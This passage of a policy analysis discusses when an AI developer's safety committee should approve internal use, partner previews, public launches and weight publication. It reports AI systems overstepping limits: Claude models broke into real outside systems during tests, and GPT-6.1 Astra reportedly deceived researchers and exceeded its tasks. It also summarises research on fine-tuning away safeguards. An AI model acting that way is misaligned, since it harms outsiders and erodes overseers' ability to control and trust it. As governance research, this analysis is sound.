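The remaining premise is that a model can do damage before any customer has it. Until 2026 this was largely a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

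In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without anyone intending it to. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders while only the developer's staff are running it, so a committee whose authority begins at launch may gain it too late. They are weaker evidence for requiring sign-off on internal deployment. The break-ins happened in tests, which the usual definition of internal deployment excludes, so a committee with full authority over such deployment would still have had no vote on the evaluations that went wrong. A rule about isolating tests would have been more relevant.

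One of the models in the October report, Claude Haiku 4.5, was already available to customers. This supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to define internal deployment by the task rather than by who else has the model.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It now says that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as external deployment.

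### GPT-6.1 Astra and the 14-day wait

In September 2026, weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal testing the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

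It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after that decision. A power to halt releases would not by itself prevent this, because an unreleased model can still write code and run experiments inside the company. The reported faults would matter at least as much there, since a model that exceeds its instructions could cause a disaster in the system that trains the next model, rather than just a nuisance in a customer's calendar. A statute could address this fairly simply by requiring a committee that blocks a launch, or learns that management has called one off, to decide at the same time whether internal use may continue.

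Anthropic is experimenting with a rule on internal use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful.

The 14-day wait is longer than the 24 hours before Mythos Preview's wide internal use, but it restricts only capabilities research. Unlike sign-off, it ends whether or not a committee approves. Fourteen days would give a committee time to meet, though, and a law could give the committee a veto by requiring its agreement before the research starts. Anthropic will have to decide when a model is finished enough for the 14 days to begin and which projects are capabilities research, so the experiment may show whether those distinctions work in practice.

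### "Extensively", and other gaps in the law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use, although their definition of "deploy" does not. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper observe that it could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how heavily the company relies on its output.

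The ten researchers with 2,000 copies, for instance, use the model extensively by volume but hardly by headcount. The wording also assumes that somebody decides to use the model extensively. If use grows gradually, there may be no such decision to trigger the review. This wording is tolerable in a law that requires developers to describe their own procedures, but in a sign-off rule it would let management decide when the committee's authority began.

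Both laws also require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If engineers start using a model in April and the public gets it in July, a summary covering April to June could arrive around launch.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these two laws, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the EU's AI Act. The first is scope ambiguity, because terms such as "extensively" leave it unclear whether internal use triggers a duty at all. The second is static compliance, because the laws require checks at fixed points while internal models can change continuously. The third is information asymmetry, because regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

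Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code and weights, but it would first need to know that the developer had a model powerful enough for the bill to apply, which only the developer knows. New York's registration rule helps a little because it identifies the developers, but it doesn't identify their internal models.

A committee inside the company is better placed than a regulator here because it already knows which developer to ask, but it still depends on staff to tell it which models are running. A law could require the developer to keep a register of internal models, showing when each got new permissions, and to give the committee access to it. The state could inspect the register later, which would make it harder for a company to claim that a model was never in real use.

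### Does the EU's AI Act reach internal use?

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the act covers it. The most direct argument for coverage is that the act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system doesn't require its users to be outside the developer.

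Pistillo also argues that internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase it does not define. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in the trader's own business. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

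Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes two further ways the act can apply, both based on geography. The act applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which might include an American developer's European staff. It also applies where people in the EU use a system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

The arguments against coverage come from the wording on models and from two exceptions:

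- **Models and systems.** The act speaks of putting *systems* into service, and for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo's answer is that staff rarely use a bare model. They use one with tools and permissions attached, which makes it part of a system, and a recital treats a model inside a system that the provider puts into service as placed on the market.
- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads this narrowly, so that it covers a model built to study how models work but not one that helps develop the next product.
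- **Work before deployment.** On Apollo Research's reading, the act's exemption for earlier research, testing and development, in Article 2(8), ends when internal deployment begins.

The case for coverage seems stronger for systems than for models. The recital that Pistillo relies on also says that duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could say that its research assistant fits this description. A critic could reply that building the next model is essential to the product. That is plausible for a tool that writes training code, but less so for one that summarises meetings.

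Geography may matter more in practice. Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will read "in the Union". If a developer based in California switched off access for its European offices and kept the output in the United States, most of the grounds for applying the act would be doubtful.

If the act does apply, companies that signed its code of practice have committed to proceed with the "development" or "use" of a model only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment has nearly the same scope as a sign-off rule, but the company makes the judgement, and no independent committee has to agree. Kwon and Casper add that if a model stays internal, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places the model on the market.

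### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internally deployed models. They would prioritise four items that they judge most useful for the least burden: the worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond to them; how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of public ones; the safeguards in place; and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

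A committee would want much the same information before giving its approval. The share of changes that people review is especially informative, because a developer may describe a model as supervised when staff barely look at what it does.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if there is a significant change. One definition, which they take from other researchers, counts a change as significant if it invalidates the developer's existing safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough for a given use. The committee would then not have to review every small adjustment. But the developer would be judging its own argument, so Charnock and colleagues add that it should report new privileged uses even if it thinks the old safety case covers them.

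One proposed answer to the secrecy objection is to publish summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders. There is some evidence that this works. A researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

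Charnock and colleagues also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the published frameworks give regulators a written record to check against. This seems optimistic, because such a record is little help in discovering a model or use that the company left out.

### Choosing a marker

A drafter who wants a firmer test than "extensively" could require sign-off when some observable fact about the model's use changes. According to Kwon and Casper, criteria based on what a system does follow the risk fairly well but depend on the developer's own reports, while mechanical thresholds such as computing use are easier to verify but may catch the wrong systems. The table applies four possible markers to the hard cases.

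| Marker | Coding agent, ten researchers | Coding agent, all staff | Model that helps train its successor | Test connected to the internet by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 users | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Compute spent running the model | Depends on the number of copies | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on the size of the test |
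| Permissions granted | Covered if it can change shared code | Covered if it can change shared code | Covered if it can affect the training run | Covered only if accidental access counts |
| Use in AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The number of users is the easiest marker to check, but also the easiest to get around. A developer could keep the number of accounts low and let each one run hundreds of copies of the model. It could also have a small team run the model as a service for everyone else, and argue that only the team's members count as users.

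A limit on compute would catch the heavy use that a headcount misses. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a limit of 10^23 operations would allow 250 billion tokens. At a million tokens an hour, one copy would take 250,000 hours to reach the limit. The ten researchers with 2,000 copies would reach it in just over five days, while ten people who each ran one copy for five hours a day would take more than 13 years.

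Kwon and Casper note that such a limit would also cap how much a developer could use a model before complying. But a developer could get more work out of the same limit by using a smaller distilled model that did nearly the same work with fewer operations, or by restarting the count with each new version. Counting testing towards the limit would also mean that the developers that test most thoroughly reach it soonest, while exempting testing would give developers a reason to call ordinary work testing.

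Permissions are a marker more closely tied to the danger, because a model that can change the training code or reach the internet can do more harm than one that only answers questions. A developer could evade this marker by giving the model no permissions and having an employee approve all its proposals without reading them. The developer could also let the model send instructions to an older, approved system that already had the access. The rule would need to count whatever the model can do through other systems and treat approval without real review as permission.

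Use in AI research is the marker that most directly targets what Apollo Research considers one of the most consequential uses of internal models, but it depends heavily on how work is labeled. The same improvement to a training program could be labeled capabilities research, safety research or maintenance, and a developer under a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait would be tempted to choose one of the last two. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks prevents this by including all three, but it then covers much of what an AI company does, including work with models already available to the public.

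Permissions are probably the best main marker, because the developer can log each grant and ask for approval beforehand. A compute limit could also cover models that do an enormous amount of work with modest access. A developer would have to falsify two sets of records or split the work among several models to avoid both. Neither marker would reliably catch a test that staff had connected to the internet by mistake, so the law would still need to make the testing exemption depend on isolation.

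## Hosted access, from partner previews to public launch

Once its own staff are using a model, a developer usually gives outsiders access in stages. A few evaluators get it first, then some trusted companies, then customers who pay or join a waiting list, and eventually everyone. The main change between stages is who has an account. A drafter who wants a safety committee to sign off before "release" therefore has to choose which stage counts as release, and a developer in a hurry will prefer a later one.

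### From evaluators to everyone

The numbers in this table are only rough, since developers use words such as "preview" and "beta" for very different programmes.

| Step | Who gets access | Number of users | Usual terms | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Testing groups and government testers | Tens | They may test the model and report on it | Easy, since only the tests stop |
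| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | Dozens of organisations, sometimes with thousands of staff each | A negotiated contract, often for a stated purpose | Quick, but partners may have built the model into their work |
| Paying testers | Customers on an early-access plan | Thousands | Standard terms and a fee | Quick, but the developer owes people something |
| Waiting list | Anyone who applies, in batches | Thousands to millions | Standard terms | Quick, but very visible |
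| Public API or app | Anyone | Millions | Standard terms | Quick, but other companies' products may stop working |

Closing an account doesn't take back what the model has already produced. A partner that used a preview to find a vulnerability in someone's software still knows about the flaw.

The simplest trigger would be access by any outsider, but the committee would then have to approve a model before outside evaluators could test it. A payment trigger seems clearer, since invoices would show when it was met, but it is also easy to avoid. When Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it offered them up to $100 million in credits, so a trigger based on payment could have missed a great deal of use. Open sign-up would be the latest trigger of the three, and thousands of people may already rely on the model by then.

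A better criterion is probably whether somebody relies on the output for a purpose of their own, which is also what separates internal deployment from testing. By that criterion, a company has received a release if its contract lets it use the model's answers to serve its customers or repair its software.

### Three launches that are hard to classify

If a developer opens a preview to 50 large companies and each gives the model to 20,000 staff, the developer has 50 customers and a million users. If one of the companies also uses the model in its customer-service chat, members of the public are using it too. Under a trigger that counts customers, this would be a small event. A drafter who wants a numerical limit should therefore count everyone who can send the model a request, including through a partner's product. Under the test of own purposes, the number doesn't matter, and the preview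 becomes a release on the first day that any of the 50 companies is allowed to use the model for ordinary work.

A trial on a random 1% of users is smaller in proportion but riskier in some ways. If an app has 500 million users, the trial reaches 5 million people. The developer hasn't vetted them, and most won't know they are in a trial. Because they are chosen at random, the group contains the same proportion of bad actors as the public. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a serious crime, the trial gives the new model to about 50 such users.

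A committee should treat a trial that compares two models on ordinary users as a small public launch, because those users are asking for help with their homework and tax returns. The developer would call the trial a test, and it could argue that the state laws' exception for access given mainly to evaluate a model applies, since its own purpose is to compare the models. A trial in a single country, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India, raises the same difficulty.

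The third product is an app that anyone can open, with the word "experimental" under its name. The label might be useful because it warns people not to depend on the app and makes it less awkward for the developer to withdraw it. But it doesn't change who can use the model or what they can do with it. Some other products with the same label are limited to perhaps 200 named testers who have agreed to strict terms. A statute could provide that what a developer calls a product has no bearing on whether the trigger applies.

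### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its restricted preview on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, by scanning their own and open-source software for weaknesses and fixing them. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

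At that price, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens if none of it is spent on input. So the preview restricted who could use the model and for what purpose, but the amount of use could still be very large.

The preview had no announced end date, and its start date is also somewhat unclear, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it said that existing members would move to a tier of its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for access. Later Mythos models have also gone only to vetted organisations.

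Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. If a safety committee's authority began at public launch, the committee would never have voted on the model, even though about 200 organisations were to have access and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public.

That doesn't prove a committee should have delayed the preview. The restriction was itself a safety measure, meant to give defenders a head start before other companies built similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. Each week of review would have shortened that head start. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A committee might well have approved the preview, but it could at least have asked which partners were on the list and what would happen if one of them misused the model or had its account stolen.

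### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June 2026, although it had wanted a public launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The request was the first the US government had made to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

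The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies. They could use the three versions of GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ChatGPT users had to wait. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview opened.

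Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that, according to OpenAI, the company supplied names and the government gave feedback.

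Sharing a company's name with the government only gives the government notice. But if OpenAI would have dropped any company the government objected to, the government had a veto over recipients, whatever the announcement called it. A safety committee with the same power could, for example, approve a model for hospitals and software maintainers and refuse it to everyone else, which may be more useful than a single vote on the model.

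The change of plan also shows how a narrow trigger can take effect too late. If a law had required a committee's sign-off only before a public launch, the government's request would have moved the committee's deadline from June 26 to July 9, but the first customers would still have started on June 26. The government's added caution would have reduced the committee's review before customers got the model.

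### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order behind these events on June 2, 2026. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a scheme that works in four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
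2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

There is no fifth step for the public launch. The order also disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

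Press accounts often describe the third step differently. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* summarises the order as asking companies to share models with the government "before they are released to the public". Scientific American uses "before they are released", and Roytburg and Nolan use "before broader release". These last two phrases are vague but not wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) both keep the order's wording.

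The GPT-5.6 rollout illustrates the problem with the public-release version. If the government's 30 days of testing had been counted back from the public launch on July 9, they would have started on June 9, and 20 companies would already have been using the model for the last 13 days. If they had been counted back from the partner preview on June 26, testing would have started on May 27 and ended before any of those companies had access. OpenAI's actual timetable was closer to the second schedule, since Axios reports that it had been previewing the model with the government for about a month by June 26.

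The difference is even larger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned no public release, so a 30-day period before public release would never have begun. The version of the order reported in some of the press would therefore not cover the kind of model that prompted it, although the order's actual wording does.

A drafter shouldn't copy the order's wording into a sign-off rule without changes. "Trusted partners" is undefined, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. If the term includes independent evaluators, the government gets access before they do, which leaves them less time to report before launch. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so an afternoon would satisfy it.

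The wording also depends on there being partners. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, read the order to mean that a narrow release to partners will come before any broad one. But OpenAI originally planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, and on a literal reading, the 30 days would then have no date to count back from. "Before anyone other than a government tester receives access" would be clearer.

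### The August framework

The agencies finished the scheme by its August 1 deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right asked for publication in September, and that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers. Open-weight models also fall outside the review, according to the Japanese headline of クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026).

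A records request by the advocacy group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The four steps in the order are therefore the best public guide to how the scheme works, though the agencies may have added to them.

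Even with a complete copy of the order, a developer might not be able to tell whether its model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order leaves the definition of "advanced cyber capabilities" to the classified process, sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer, and provides for sharing results only "as appropriate". If the government's findings are classified, safety committee members may need security clearances to read the most relevant evidence about the model they are voting on.

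The committee would need more than a favourable result, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities. They don't show whether the model deceives its users or helps someone make a biological weapon.

### Voluntary in law, licensing in practice?

Officially, the scheme is voluntary. When Axios reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. The text of the order supports this, as Levi and colleagues note that it contains no penalty for staying out, although a company that does so might be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts.

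Critics think the order's text is irrelevant. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest Mythos model and its public counterpart, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Wilson Sonsini had already noticed a legal gap in the order, whose disclaimer of licensing does not mention export controls.

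The Center is a progressive think tank that firmly opposes the administration, but others have reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan). *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

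The official is right about the law, since a developer that refused a request would break no rule in the order. But the critics' account of what happened to GPT-5.6 is more convincing. Quartz (2026) also judged that the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary review in the order. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market, and it gave up a planned public launch, sent the government its customers' names and waited for the testing to finish. These events involved only two companies and took place before the framework existed, so they are weaker evidence of how the finished scheme treats a developer that refuses.

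Most of the critics' complaints would apply equally to a safety committee with badly drafted rules. If product managers don't know which previews need approval, what the committee is looking for, or when it must answer, they will either ask about everything or find reasons not to ask. OpenAI's committee at least works inside the company, so managers can call someone to find out.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether 30 days is long enough to test a model, settle disagreements about the results and fix the problems. If the two sides still disagree when the period ends, the developer can apparently go ahead. Under a sign-off rule, the developer would have to wait for the committee's approval. That gives the committee more power but makes its delays more damaging, so the law would need to set a deadline for the committee as well as for the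 company.

### Should a preview need sign-off?

The main argument for requiring sign-off before a preview is that a later refusal would take away something companies already use, and perhaps pay for, rather than withhold something new. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write security patches and check software before they ship it, so cutting them off would itself do some harm. Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists the company's apology to customers for the disruption when Mythos 5 became unavailable. The Commerce Department was willing to cause that disruption, but part-time directors might hesitate, especially if management could show them how much revenue would be lost.

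The opposing argument is that a committee needs evidence that only real use can provide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a frontier model can do depends on the tools and instructions people give it. OpenAI wanted its preview to show whether the new safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The second is hard to learn from laboratory tests.

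The size of a preview strongly affects how much it reveals. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million conversations. If 200 testers each hold 50 conversations a day, they produce 300,000 in a month. Their chance of encountering the fault is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If 50 companies each have 1,000 people holding 20 conversations a day, they produce a million a day and have a 95% chance of encountering it within three days.

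The larger preview provides much better evidence, but it is also much more like a release. The calculation overstates the evidence from both previews because it assumes that testers use the model as the public would, and that somebody notices the fault and tells the committee. Security engineers at a bank probably won't try to write ransomware, so a preview that finds no faults is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than about accidents.

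On balance, a preview in which partners can use the model for their own work should need the committee's sign-off. Unlike at a public launch, the committee would only have to decide whether the preview's recipients, terms and end date are acceptable, rather than whether the model is safe for everyone. It could often make that decision in a few days. It would vote again before the public launch, when it has the preview's results.

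If a preview has an end date and access expires unless the committee renews it, partners know from the start that they may lose the model and will be slower to build their business around it. The deadline also gives management a reason to bring the evidence to the committee promptly, which an open-ended preview like Glasswing does not.

A developer can sometimes gather evidence about safeguards without giving users access to the dangerous model. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model before using them with models as strong as Mythos Preview. This would show whether the safeguards interfere with ordinary work, but not how people use the stronger model.

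### An exemption for evaluators

It is hard to write an exemption from sign-off for evaluators that a developer can't stretch to cover its customers. The "primary purpose" exception in the state laws doesn't limit how long access lasts or how many people have it.

A limit on purpose does the most to keep customers from counting as evaluators. The contract could allow evaluators to use the model's output only to test the model and report on it. Under this rule, JPMorganChase would not have been an evaluator of Mythos Preview, because it had access in order to examine its own software. The GPT-5.6 partners are harder to classify. OpenAI was watching them do normal work to see how the safeguards performed, so the normal work was the test. But the partners presumably kept the code the model wrote for them, and a rule based on what happens to the output would count their access as a release.

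The number of evaluators also needs a limit, or a developer could sign up 10,000 "testers". A statute might allow 200 named people across all outside groups and cap each person's usage so that no one can run thousands of copies of the model. If the limit is low and the developer fills every place, it can choose evaluators who are likely to be lenient. To reduce that risk, the committee could choose some of them itself.

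A 60-day limit on evaluators' access, with a possible extension, might be reasonable. An evaluator with permanent access begins to look like a customer, and old results become less useful as the developer changes the model. But a short limit can produce hurried tests, so the committee, rather than management, should decide on extensions. The end of the period should end the evaluators' access without permitting the developer to launch. Under the executive order, the end of the government's 30 days apparently does permit a launch.

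Government testers should probably be exempt from these limits. Levi and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before deployment by agreement with developers. CAISI does similar work in the United States. A company committee has little reason to restrict these testers' access, and a law that let it do so would give a developer an excuse to keep them out.

Evaluators may also need a helpful-only version of the model. The exemption would then let the riskiest version leave the company with the least review. To prevent this, the law could require evaluators to meet security standards before they receive access, as Anthropic required of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June. Small academic groups might struggle to meet those standards on their own computers, but the developer could let them work on its own secure computers.

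## Publication of model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would keep under any form of hosted access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts a model as open-weight even if the developer keeps its training data and code private. Most open-weight models are therefore not "open source" in the full sense.

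A drafter should define publication by who can get the weights, whatever the licence says, because a criminal who downloads them can ignore the licence. By this definition, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published its Kimi K3 model when it released the weights in July 2026, even though *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the licence places commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model.

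### Four ways for weights to leave the developer

| How the weights leave | Who gets a copy | What the developer can do afterwards | Could a committee approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Stop offering the download | Yes |
| Licence to a cloud host | A company that sells access to the model | Enforce or end the contract | Yes |
| Sharing with a research partner | Named researchers | Enforce the contract and demand deletion | Yes |
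| Theft or leak | The thief, and possibly everyone | Warn people and try to limit the spread | No |

When a developer licenses weights to a cloud host, the host's customers can use the model but don't receive the weights. A committee can therefore treat the licence much like an API launch, with an added check on the host's security. Sharing weights with researchers is harder to classify. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A programme that accepts nearly every applicant is close to publication. A statute could count any transfer as publication if the developer can't name everyone who is allowed to hold a copy.

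When a model is stolen, the committee has no developer decision to approve, although it could approve the security measures that make theft less likely. If a model leaks, the developer should still need approval before publishing it officially. An official download is easier to find and safer to install than a stolen file, so it would probably reach many more people.

### Copies that nobody can recall

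A committee that has approved a model for an API may need to vote again before the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

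After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still slow its spread by ending official downloads, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. A model's size also limits who can run a copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so most people will use it through a hosting company that could agree to stop offering it. But a well-funded criminal group or a hostile state could run it privately, and those are the users a committee would worry about most.

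### How long the safeguards last

Outsiders can also remove a published model's safeguards. They can leave out filters that run alongside the model, so what remains is mostly the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that training withstands attacks. The researchers attacked 21 open models in nine ways, most of which involved fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). The researchers counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%, because a model that answers harmful requests but has lost the relevant knowledge isn't very dangerous.

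For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. The most effective defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company could remove some of them by accident.

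The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93, so there is no sign that size helps. The attacks can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report their defences withstanding thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one update to the weights), but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

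These results concern refusals, and removing a model's refusals can't expose knowledge it never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, with no loss of general ability. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that safeguards can always be removed cheaply. However, Casper and colleagues note that a filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if somebody gives it a textbook, and that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

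Filtering has been less effective against hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed security-related data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's comparison of this model with a version trained on that data. Each version had three attempts at writing working attacks on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but a committee told only that Moonshot had removed the security data would have badly underestimated the model's remaining ability to hack.

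Hosted models don't always have strong safeguards. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were published, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Publishing the weights of such a model mainly removes the developer's ability to monitor users and close accounts, because the model already refused few harmful requests.

Weak safeguards may still be worth including. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of publishing weights, notes that such safeguards can deter opportunists who lack the skill to remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for everyone else.

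### Improvements that escape review

After a model's weights are published, other people can train it further and connect it to better tools without asking the developer's committee. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how much a published model can improve. Moonshot describes it on Kimi's website as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text). According to Maier, the ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training increased, and K3.1 Pro remained well ahead of K3 even after the filtering. Anyone with enough computing power could have tried something similar once Moonshot published K3's weights in July.

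Few people have Moonshot's resources, however, and extra training doesn't always make a model dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even with OpenAI's expertise, the resulting model was weaker than o3, one of the company's closed models. So improvements escape review, but their size depends on the model and who is working on it.

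### What a refusal would cost

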